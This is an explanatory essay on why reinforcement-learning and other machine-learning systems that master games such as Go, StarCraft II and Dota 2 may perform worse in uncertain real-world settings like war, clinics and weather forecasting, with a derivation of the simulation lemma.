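# Why machine-learning systems that excel at games may do worse in random, complex real-world conditions, including war

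## What do games give a learning system that the real world does not?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data or practice instead of following instructions a programmer has written out. Since 2016, such programs have beaten leading human players at the board game Go and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and in 2020 one beat a US Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight. Researchers disagree about what these victories imply for work outside games. Many researchers and defence analysts hold that skill acquired in a virtual environment carries over poorly to random, complex and hostile settings, with war as the extreme example. That argument is hard to assess as stated, because games differ from battlefields in several ways, some of which matter far more than others. Knowing how the game-playing programs learn helps to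 sort out these differences.

### Learning to play Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to enclose more of the board than the other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of legal moves at a typical turn at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves. A program that plays Go chooses its moves using a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary, so the program plays at random.

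Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The program plays a game and receives a reward, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A single game gives almost no information about which moves were good, since winners play bad moves too. Over very many games, good moves appear more often on the winning side and the luck averages out.

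The programs that later mastered StarCraft II and Dota 2 belong to a family of methods in which each adjustment has roughly this form:

change in θ ∝ (G − V) × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and G for the total reward that followed. V is the network's forecast of that reward from the situation alone. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. If the reward exceeded the forecast, the bracket is positive and the program will choose action a more often in situations like s; if the reward fell short, the program will choose it less often. To use the formula, somebody has to define G, and something has to supply situations and outcomes in enormous numbers.

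For Go, that supply comes from self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so even a small improvement shows in the results, and no human has to play. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied positions from tens of thousands of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played randomly at first, but later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts. Both programs also searched ahead through possible continuations at each turn, which they could do because the rules of Go determine exactly which position follows from any move.

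### Hidden information and centuries of practice

Both players in Go see the whole board, but most practical problems involve partial observability, meaning that the system sees only part of the situation that determines what happens next. Noam Brown, then a doctoral student working on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, complained to Quanta Magazine that most AI researchers had neglected hidden information. Self-play has nevertheless succeeded in games that hide information from the players. Libratus, a program Brown wrote with Tuomas Sandholm, had already beaten four professional poker players in January 2017. In early 2018, StarCraft II was still considered a game that AI could not win, but that had changed by the end of 2019.

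In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while a "fog of war" hides the parts of the map where the player has no units. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight under a similar fog. To deal with the fog, the policies for both games take in the history of observations since the game began, so an army that went out of view a minute ago can still influence the next move.

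DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that StarCraft strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program that plays only its latest self may repeat the cycle forever without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents played themselves and all earlier players, most often those that still beat them, while "exploiter" agents looked for weaknesses in the others. OpenAI used a simpler method for its Dota program, OpenAI Five, which played its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the rest.

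Game-playing programs practiced far more than any person could. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the program's first version, each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days. For the stronger version later that year, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents for 44 days, running 16,000 matches at a time for each. At normal game speed without breaks, that would be about 1,900 years of play per agent. OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five played Dota 2 against itself for about 45,000 years over ten calendar months. A person who had played nonstop since the game's release in 2013 would have had about six years of practice by then. These 2019 figures show how much experience that generation of methods used to reach the top of one game.

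Both teams also played under restrictions. The first AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, but it played only one of the game's three races, against that same race, on a single map. It could also read the properties of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. One of the same professionals beat a prototype that used a camera and had trained for seven days. The later version used a camera view, took at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and played all three races. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the European server, playing on four of the seven maps then in use.

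OpenAI Five could handle 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues removed several items that let a player control more than one unit, because supporting them would have complicated the engineering, and they wrote scripts by hand for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy equipment. The program then beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to nil in April 2019. It also won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games in four days of open play against the public. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, but without them the program still won about 99 per cent.

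The victories are still meaningful despite these restrictions. But the restrictions show that the team could remove features of the environment that proved awkward, which the users of a military system cannot do.

### What the game supplies

The most valuable thing a game gives a learning program is an exact copy of the environment where it will later compete. A simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment, and its fidelity is how closely it matches that environment. Go and Dota 2 can be simulated with complete fidelity because training and matches use the same rules. A less exact simulator can produce a sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how well a policy performs in simulation and in reality. Chelsea Finn, then working on robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the celebrated results had all come from settings that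 researchers could simulate perfectly. Finn said that a simulator could provide the basic physics for a robot arm but missed the details of touching a surface, so the arm still had to practice screwing on a real bottle cap. The human opponent is the one part of a match that the game software does not contain, and unusual play has led some of these systems to make mistakes.

The simulated copy can also produce training experience faster than the real world can. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a project at the US Army Research Laboratory to train an "artificial commander" and lists what the project needed from a simulator. The simulator had to let the policy act through a software interface, run faster than real time, run in many copies at once and vary its conditions between runs, while representing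 terrain, visibility, communications and weapons realistically. The researchers found no simulator that met every requirement without modification, and they adapted two platforms, one of which was StarCraft II. Real equipment cannot run faster than real time, and each hour of flying requires an aircraft.

Mistakes in a game have no lasting consequences, and the system can always start again. When AlphaStar lost a match, the software set up another. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on this, because a program that starts from trial and error learns that an action is bad by taking it, usually many times. No hospital or air force could accept the consequences of so many mistakes, so they have to rely on simulation, records of past events and a limited number of supervised trials.

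Games also provide a clear score. AlphaStar received plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss, and nobody could dispute the result. Even in a game, this signal may be too sparse to learn from. The designers of OpenAI Five used their knowledge of Dota to add rewards for things like gathering resources, and found these additions important for training. They could still check their choices against the number of games won. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in uncertain situations, and someone has to turn all of that into a number without a similar check. Quanta Magazine cites an example from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay with the goal of engaging people. The most engaging behavior it learned was posting racist insults,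 and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

A game can allow an immense number of actions. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, compared with about 250 in Go. But the rules fix which actions are possible and what each one does. In the real world, an action's effect can change, as when damage alters how an aircraft responds to its controls.

Conditions in a game also stay nearly constant. Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its rules or probabilities change over time, and both teams faced a mild form of this. Dota's publisher kept altering the game while OpenAI Five was in training. Partly for that reason, Berner and colleagues developed "surgery", a technique that carries an old network's skill over into a new version of the game or of the network, and they used it more than twenty times in ten months. One such change came eight days before the match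 with Team OG. StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's evaluation; Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain the program and used the four maps that remained from the old set. They also noted that their evaluation measured strength under "approximately stationary conditions" and did not directly measure how far an opponent could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Even the Dota team, which had to deal with more change, could practise in each new version before a match, which is not possible when an enemy changes tactics.

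Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, compared ten games with ten military command processes. According to a summary by Goecks and colleagues, the real tasks were very different from many of the games, mostly because games have fixed and well-defined rules, which AI agents regularly exploit. Some real problems are more like games, so what matters is how many of a game's advantages a given task retains. Quanta Magazine gave protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its shape, as an example of a scientific problem that resembles chess. Chemists know the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but the number of possibilities makes the problem difficult.

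### From the dogfight to the eye clinic

The best-known application of this reasoning to war is *Rage Against the Algorithm* (Afina 2020), a comment for the London policy institute Chatham House, published in August 2020 after the simulated dogfight. A senior official of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the contest, had said that such tools were ready for weapons designers. Afina replied that the result did not show readiness for the battlefield, because the winning program had full awareness of the situation and had trained repeatedly on the rules and limits of its environment. Afina wrote that such virtual environments do not reflect the risks, hazards and unpredictability of real combat, where visibility may be poor, weather may affect the aircraft and the adversary may do something unforeseen.

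The article also raises two objections that have less to do with unpredictability. The first concerns hardware. A pilotless aircraft can turn harder than a human body could stand, but the same acceleration may damage the sensors the program depends on, and an enemy can jam its electronics. The second concerns law. The dogfight tested whether a program could control an aircraft and counter an opponent, but not whether it could tell civilians from combatants, judge whether the harm of a strike would be proportionate, or call off an attack. The contest's score therefore left out much of what a commander must answer for. Afina did not oppose military AI and expected it to bring tremendous advantages, but demanded that developers establish its reliability first.

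A learned policy does not need a programmed response for each situation. Go has more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, so AlphaGo Zero constantly met positions it had never seen, and it played them well. Afina's claim that every eventuality "would need to be programmed" in line with the commander's intent describes an older kind of software and is the weakest step in the article. The real difficulty is distribution shift, in which the inputs in use differ statistically from those in training. A new Go position still comes from the same game as the training positions, whereas fog over a runway differs from the training data of a system trained only in clear air.

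Afina turned to medicine for evidence that performance changes outside the laboratory. Google had built a program to examine photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The program learned from photographs, not from games or a simulator, so the comparison is relevant to distribution shift but not to self-play. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who were using the program at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found a gap between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with few resources could produce.

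MIT Technology Review's account of the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the program could identify signs of the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In the clinics, where nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections delayed the other images, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

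The laboratory tests had not given warning of this. An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable" (clear enough to judge), so it could not measure how often a clinic would produce ungradable ones.

Later studies found the program accurate in clinical use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed it through live use at nine Thai sites and reported an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for sight-threatening disease, against 93.5 per cent for the specialists who checked its work. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 4,537 photographs from India, where the program has screened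 more than 600,000 people. Among the gradable photographs, the program caught 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 per cent of the others. It still declared 20.9 per cent of the sample ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1 per cent for human graders. Some of those photographs were bad, but the program rejected more than the graders did because its developers had set the threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses.

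So the system kept its diagnostic skill in the clinic but could serve a smaller share of patients. This is strong evidence that a laboratory score can omit something important, but poor evidence that learned skill declines in real conditions. The remedy was partly organisational. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. An aircraft with a blurred view of an opponent has much less time for a second look than a clinic does.

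### Four claims

The argument about games and war therefore contains at least four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

1. Training worlds differ from reality.
2. The difference degrades performance.
3. Test scores do not reveal the loss.
4. War is an especially hard case.

Except in games, training environments almost certainly differ from reality, but we can conclude little from that alone. Human pilots train in simulators that are wrong in many details and then fly real aircraft. Whether the difference hurts performance depends on which details are wrong and whether the policy relies on them, and only experiments can determine this for a given system. The Thai clinics show that the answer may also depend on which kind of performance we measure.

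If developers know exactly how much worse a system will do in use, users could plan around the loss. The danger is a test that leaves out the same conditions as the training, as the test on gradable photographs did. A high score is then weak evidence of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs as required under stated conditions, because the stated conditions do not include the ones that matter.

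War might be especially hard because weather, damage, interference, time pressure and enemy action remove most of a game's advantages at once, and because the enemy has a motive to look for whatever the training left out. But military tasks vary a good deal. Deciding whether the people beside a vehicle are soldiers is less like Go than keeping an aircraft stable in flight is, because flight stability involves well-understood physics and has a clear measure of success.

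## Is randomness itself the obstacle?

Randomness alone cannot explain the gap between games and war. An environment is stochastic, or random, if the same action in the same situation can have different outcomes. Backgammon is stochastic because dice determine which moves a player may make, yet by the mid-1990s a computer played it about as well as the best humans. One common explanation for the gap is that games are orderly while the real world is stochastic and complex, but "stochastic and complex" covers at least five things, which place very different demands on a learning system.

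Chance with known odds is the simplest kind of uncertainty. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and nobody has to collect data to know that. Hidden information, such as the cards in an opponent's hand, is already fixed, but the player can't see it. When the odds are unknown, nobody yet knows how often each outcome occurs. For example, a firm that has just designed a pump cannot say how many will fail in their first winter. Odds can also change. A century of flood records becomes a poor guide to a river once builders have paved over half the valley. Chaotic dynamics need not involve chance. A double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, follows exact laws, yet two releases that differ very slightly soon lead to completely different swings.

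Most practical decisions involve several kinds of uncertainty. An officer choosing a road for a convoy cannot see whether an ambush is waiting on it, which is hidden information. The odds that a new truck will break down are unknown, and the risk from mines changes whenever someone lays more. Calling the whole situation random doesn't show which parts a training method could handle.

### Dice and cards

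If a player knows the odds, a good decision is a matter of arithmetic. The expected value of an action *a* is the reward from each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

E[reward | a] = Σ p(outcome | a) × reward(outcome)

A learning program need not do this sum explicitly, because luck averages out over enough games.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned backgammon this way through self-play. The network takes a board position and estimates the expected result of the game. On each turn the program rolls the dice, rates the position that every legal move would produce, and plays the move with the highest rating. In its simplest form, the training rule is:

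change in w ∝ (Y_next − Y_now) × ∇Y_now

Here w stands for the network's parameters and Y for its estimates on successive turns. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_next. A lucky roll raises the estimate for the position before it and an unlucky roll lowers it, so over many games the estimate tends towards the average.

The dice did make it impractical to search many turns ahead. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, which gives several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. TD-Gammon relied on its estimates instead. A version that started with only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, and versions with some hand-designed inputs did better. The first of those lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world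 champion, by a single point. After the program's analysis showed that another opening play was better, experts dropped one they had favoured for 30 years.

Tesauro suggested that the dice had helped. A program that plays only itself at a game without chance may keep returning to the same few positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Dice push the game into positions that the program would not have chosen. They also help bring every game to an end, even between two players who move at random, so there is always a result to learn from. Finally, they make the chance of winning, which the network has to learn, vary more smoothly from one position to the next. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes that chance only slightly, whereas a small change in a chess position can turn a win into a loss.

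Other early programs lend this some support. Go has no dice, so the program described in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* needed randomness added to its choice of moves to make it explore enough. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, later produced a competitive backgammon player by a much cruder method, making random changes to a network and keeping those that won. Backgammon may simply be easy to learn by self-play, perhaps partly because of the dice, but neither result isolates their effect.

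Poker combines known odds with hidden information. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, the training algorithm compared the program's winnings with what other actions would have won, and made the more profitable actions more likely. The program could not see its opponents' cards, but a deck has only 52, so it could consider every hand they might hold. In war, the possibilities can seldom be listed this way. A commander may not know what kinds of weapon the enemy has or how many.

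### Mistaking luck for skill

Some methods do fail when chance enters, because they assume that whatever worked once will work again. The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari 2600 games for testing AI, originally contained no chance, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) examined how much a program could gain from this by testing the Brute, an algorithm that records everything it has tried and repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random change. In earlier tests under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

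Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25 per cent chance at every step of ignoring the program's new move and repeating the previous one. On the game Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308. DQN, a reinforcement-learning program that chooses each move from what is on the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, and on Space Invaders it scored slightly higher than before. A third program, which also reacts to the screen, lost a little under a fifth of its score on both games. Without sticky actions, the Brute would have looked like the best Asterix player of the three. Randomness lowered the scores of some programs that respond to events, but on Asterix only the Brute, which relied on a memorised sequence, lost most of its score.

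Programs that plan ahead can make a similar mistake. MuZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, isn't given the rules of a game. Instead, it learns a model that predicts the consequences of each move, and then searches through those predictions. The original model predicted a single outcome for each action, which suits Go but not a game with dice. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser et al., 2022) identified this as a limitation wherever chance or hidden information matters, and introduced a version called Stochastic MuZero to remove it.

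Stochastic MuZero models each step in two parts. It first predicts the deterministic effect of the player's action, such as the backgammon board just after a move. It then assigns a probability to each possible outcome of the chance event that follows, such as the next dice roll. During the search, the program selects an action at each decision and draws an outcome at random at each chance event.

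According to Schrittwieser's 2022 post, the new version matched MuZero at Go and strongly outperformed it at 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. It also did better at 2048 than earlier programs built with knowledge of the game's simulator. Without being given the odds, the model learned 21 chance outcomes for backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one for Go. Unknown odds are therefore not much of an obstacle in themselves, as long as they don't change and the system can sample outcomes as often as it needs to. Schrittwieser adds that hidden cards or fog can look like chance to the player. Ozair, Li and colleagues had already used a related design for environments with both chance and hidden information in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021).

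More data does not solve the problem for every method, however. Decision Transformer and similar systems learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, each labelled with its final score. The network learns to predict which action the player took, given the situation and the score that followed. Once it is trained, the operator specifies a high score, and the system takes the action the network predicts.

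Suppose that a gamble pays 10 or loses 20 with equal odds, for an average of −5, and that a safe option always pays 1. A record of 1,000 runs, half with each choice, would look like this:

| Choice | Runs | Ended with 10 | Ended with 1 | Ended with −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 500 | 250 | 0 | 250 | −5 |
| Safe option | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |

A sensible player compares the averages in the last column and chooses the safe option. A system that copies the runs scoring 10 uses only the column for that score. All 250 of those runs contain the gamble, so the system gambles every time and loses 5 on average. A million runs would have about the same proportions and lead to the same mistake. The system has learned P(action | reward), while a good decision depends on E[reward | action]. A staff college that studied only victories could make the same error.

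In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved that such a system can reliably reach its target only if the target is independent of luck. In a gambling task they designed, a safe choice always gave a reward of 1, but the standard method averaged −0.02 at best. On a simplified version of the game 2048, twenty times as much data made no difference to its performance.

The proposed remedy is to group runs that differ only in luck and label each run with its group's average score. In the example above, every gamble would be labelled −5 and every safe choice 1, so asking the system for the highest label would produce the safe choice. With this change, the system scored 1.0, the maximum, on the gambling task. On the game 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the standard method. An established reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of actions also found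 the safe choice, so the failure is specific to one way of learning from records. It had not shown up on the usual benchmarks because most of them involve little or no chance.

### Weather as a test of complexity

Backgammon is still very simple compared with the atmosphere, which is enormous and chaotic. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere's starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every two days, for example, measurements twice as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only two days. Weather forecasting should therefore be a good test of whether complexity by itself defeats machine learning.

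The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two kinds of forecasting system. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the equations of physics. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was trained on weather records and contains almost no built-in physics beyond simple limits, such as a rule that rainfall cannot be negative.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as the next input. The developers first trained it on the years 1979 to 2022 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics model. They then trained it on sequences of up to 72 hours so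 that it learned to work from its own imperfect output. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

AIFS went into operation on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physics-based system. For rainfall, the improvement equals half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also locates tropical cyclones much more accurately, although it underestimates their strength. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the physics-based system remains indispensable for fine detail, with a resolution of 9 km against 31 km for AIFS.

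So a learned system can beat a very good physics model in a chaotic environment. Chaos limits how far ahead either can forecast, but the physical laws stay the same, decades of records show their effects, and each new forecast starts from fresh observations. AIFS also relies a good deal on physics, since a physics-based system helps produce its training data and starting conditions. Its task is also easier than that of a system that has to act, because a forecast does not alter the weather, while a policy's actions affect the situations it meets next, so its errors can compound.

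### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this success depends on the records. They trained FourCastNet, NVIDIA's AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 (the strongest three on a five-point scale). For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from scratch and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

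The versions with strong storms in their training data forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it, while the version without them failed. When its forecast began the day before a storm crossed the threshold, it predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day and then almost level off, close to the strength of the strongest tropical storms in its training data. When the forecast began after the storm had crossed the threshold, it predicted weakening. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from this version showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed it getting near Category 5 strength within five days.

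The usual scores did not reveal that the version trained without strong storms underestimated them, because it was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the tracks of the strong ones. An emergency planner would have received a forecast of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

FourCastNet still had some success at forecasting strong storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic when the researchers removed only that region's strong storms from its training data, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues mention in their plain-language account that other AI weather models can do the same with extreme rainfall. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure falls just as low, because different physical processes drive them. The model therefore handled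 unfamiliar places better than unfamiliar kinds of event. The team expects other AI weather models to share the weakness but tested only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to train.

Newer models do much better on extremes than early critics expected. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position in about 90 per cent of cases. It still predicted peak winds that were too weak, and its range of forecasts did not fully match the real uncertainty.

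Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking heat. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models underestimate it more than physics-based models do. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that this work mainly tested models that give a single forecast. Training pushes such a forecast towards the average of possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, whereas a single run of a physics model represents one possible outcome, which can be extreme. In ensemble forecasts for 2022, they found that 39 to 45 per cent of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN, an AI ensemble. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to a similar rate, but the AI ensembles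 still scored better on extremes overall.

The objection is convincing, but it does not overturn the result of the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues defined a record separately for each location, month and time of day, so a record afternoon in London may be an ordinary one in Seville, and the training data contain many afternoons like it. Sun and colleagues instead removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data for the whole world.

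### Trouble from a software upgrade

AIFS has had more trouble with changes in its inputs than with chaos. After a good start in 2025, its forecasts began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff named "Rain Pox". *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) traces the problem to an upgrade of the physics-based system. The upgrade changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS used as a starting point, although the weather itself had not changed. AIFS had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rainfall, and the new values exposed it. Staff corrected the inputs, retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, and released the corrected version on 27 August 2025, six months after the launch.

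A larger upgrade in May 2026 improved the treatment of sea ice and the ocean. Before it took effect, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the improved inputs would make the existing AIFS worse. They had five months of trial data from the new system. Using only those data in the final stage of training did not work well, but mixing them with older data did. Errors in Arctic surface temperature still rose by as much as 30 per cent when measured against the new system's own estimate of the weather. Measured against actual observations, the AIFS ensemble still generally beat the physics-based system there. ECMWF (2026) expects that future upgrades to the physics-based system will very probably require upgrading AIFS too.

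ECMWF at least knew that the change was coming and, like the Dota 2 team, could train for it in advance.

### Which uncertainty does the damage?

Uncertainty does the most damage when a system cannot get enough relevant experience. Dice are harmless because a program can roll them millions of times. Unknown odds become a serious problem when the event is rare or trials are expensive. If a hazard strikes on average once in 1,000 missions, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the records of 1,000 missions will not include it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Changing odds are usually worse, because collecting more records from before the change does not help and may make developers overconfident. The problem is harder still when an enemy chooses when and how the odds change.

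Hidden information is manageable when someone can list the possibilities, as in poker, and much more dangerous when the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Chaos mainly shortens the time a prediction stays useful. This matters less for a system that can take new observations and correct its course than for one that has to commit to a plan.

The gusts of wind that hit an aircraft are random, but engineers can measure them and generate as many as they like for training. A new decoy may behave the same way every time and still fool a system whose training data contain nothing like it.

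## How does a small error in a simulator become a large error in behaviour?

The gusts in a simulator push on a simulated aircraft, which never handles exactly like the real one. The error at any one moment may be tiny, but errors can build up because a policy acts many times in a row, and each action starts from the situation the previous one produced.

The sim-to-real gap measures the result. For a policy π, it is

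G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

where J is the policy's average total reward in each environment. (The letter G stood for total reward in the training formula earlier; here it stands for the gap.) Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap this way for any measure of performance, as long as the same measure applies on both sides. If a delivery drone completes 98 per cent of its simulated flights and 91 per cent of its real ones, the gap is 7 percentage points. A negative gap means that the policy does better in reality. A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, though. A drone that never leaves the ground completes no flights in either environment, so its gap is zero.

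*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this gap in performance from the mismatch between environments that causes it. Much of the mismatch is in the dynamics, the rules that determine how one situation leads to the next. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, whereas real limbs bend and vibrate under load. These simulators also simplify friction and contact to save computing time, and they rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops when the motors work hard. The policy cannot observe some of the missing variables. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gets the same readings on snow as on dry ground, although the same step will end differently on each.

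Sensing is another source of mismatch. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to perfect measurements, but a real depth camera's errors vary with distance, surface and lighting, and tend to persist from one moment to the next. Many simulators also simplify actuation, which turns a command into a movement. They let a motor deliver the requested force at once, while a real motor takes time to respond, its gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter the command. Delay builds up as the system gathers an observation, computes an action and carries it out. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 25 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

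### How errors compound

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts an upper limit on how much an error in a simulator's dynamics can change a policy's expected total reward. It compares the same policy in reality and in a simulator that gives the same rewards but differs slightly in what happens after each action.

Each step gives a reward between 0 and Rmax. A discount factor g, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has weight g^t. The maximum total discounted reward for any policy is therefore Rmax × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals Rmax / (1 − g). With g = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, that maximum is 100.

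The error per step, d, is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of next situations. This measure is called the total variation distance. If a truck has a 3 per cent chance of skidding in reality and 2 per cent in the simulator, and the probabilities otherwise agree, then d = 0.01.

Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from situation s in reality, and V̂(s) the same quantity in the simulator. Each equals the immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next situation, s′:

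V(s) = r(s) + g Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + g Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the immediate rewards and leaves two parts:

V̂(s) − V(s) = g Σ [P̂(s′ | s) − P(s′ | s)] V(s′) + g Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

The first part is the effect of the simulator's error at this step. That error sends at most a share d of the probability to the wrong situations, and the values of any two situations differ by at most Rmax / (1 − g). So the first part can't exceed g × d × Rmax / (1 − g). The second part is the error from all later steps. If E is the largest value error from any starting situation, the second part can't exceed g × E. Together these give

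E ≤ g × d × Rmax / (1 − g) + g × E

and, after collecting the terms in E,

E ≤ g × d × Rmax / (1 − g)²

The factor 1 / (1 − g) appears twice because the simulator can go wrong at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. With g = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, an error of d = 0.001 allows a value error of up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. An error of d = 0.01 allows up to 99, which tells us almost nothing because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100 anyway.

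Some of this pessimism comes from the proof, which counts a fresh error at every step even for runs that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two worlds still have in common. After t steps, they share at least (1 − d)^t. For a 1 per cent error over 100 steps, this is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so there is up to a 63 per cent chance that the simulator and reality have diverged. From this, Lobel and Parr derive the tightest possible limit on the value error:

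E ≤ Rmax / (1 − g) − Rmax / (1 − g(1 − d))

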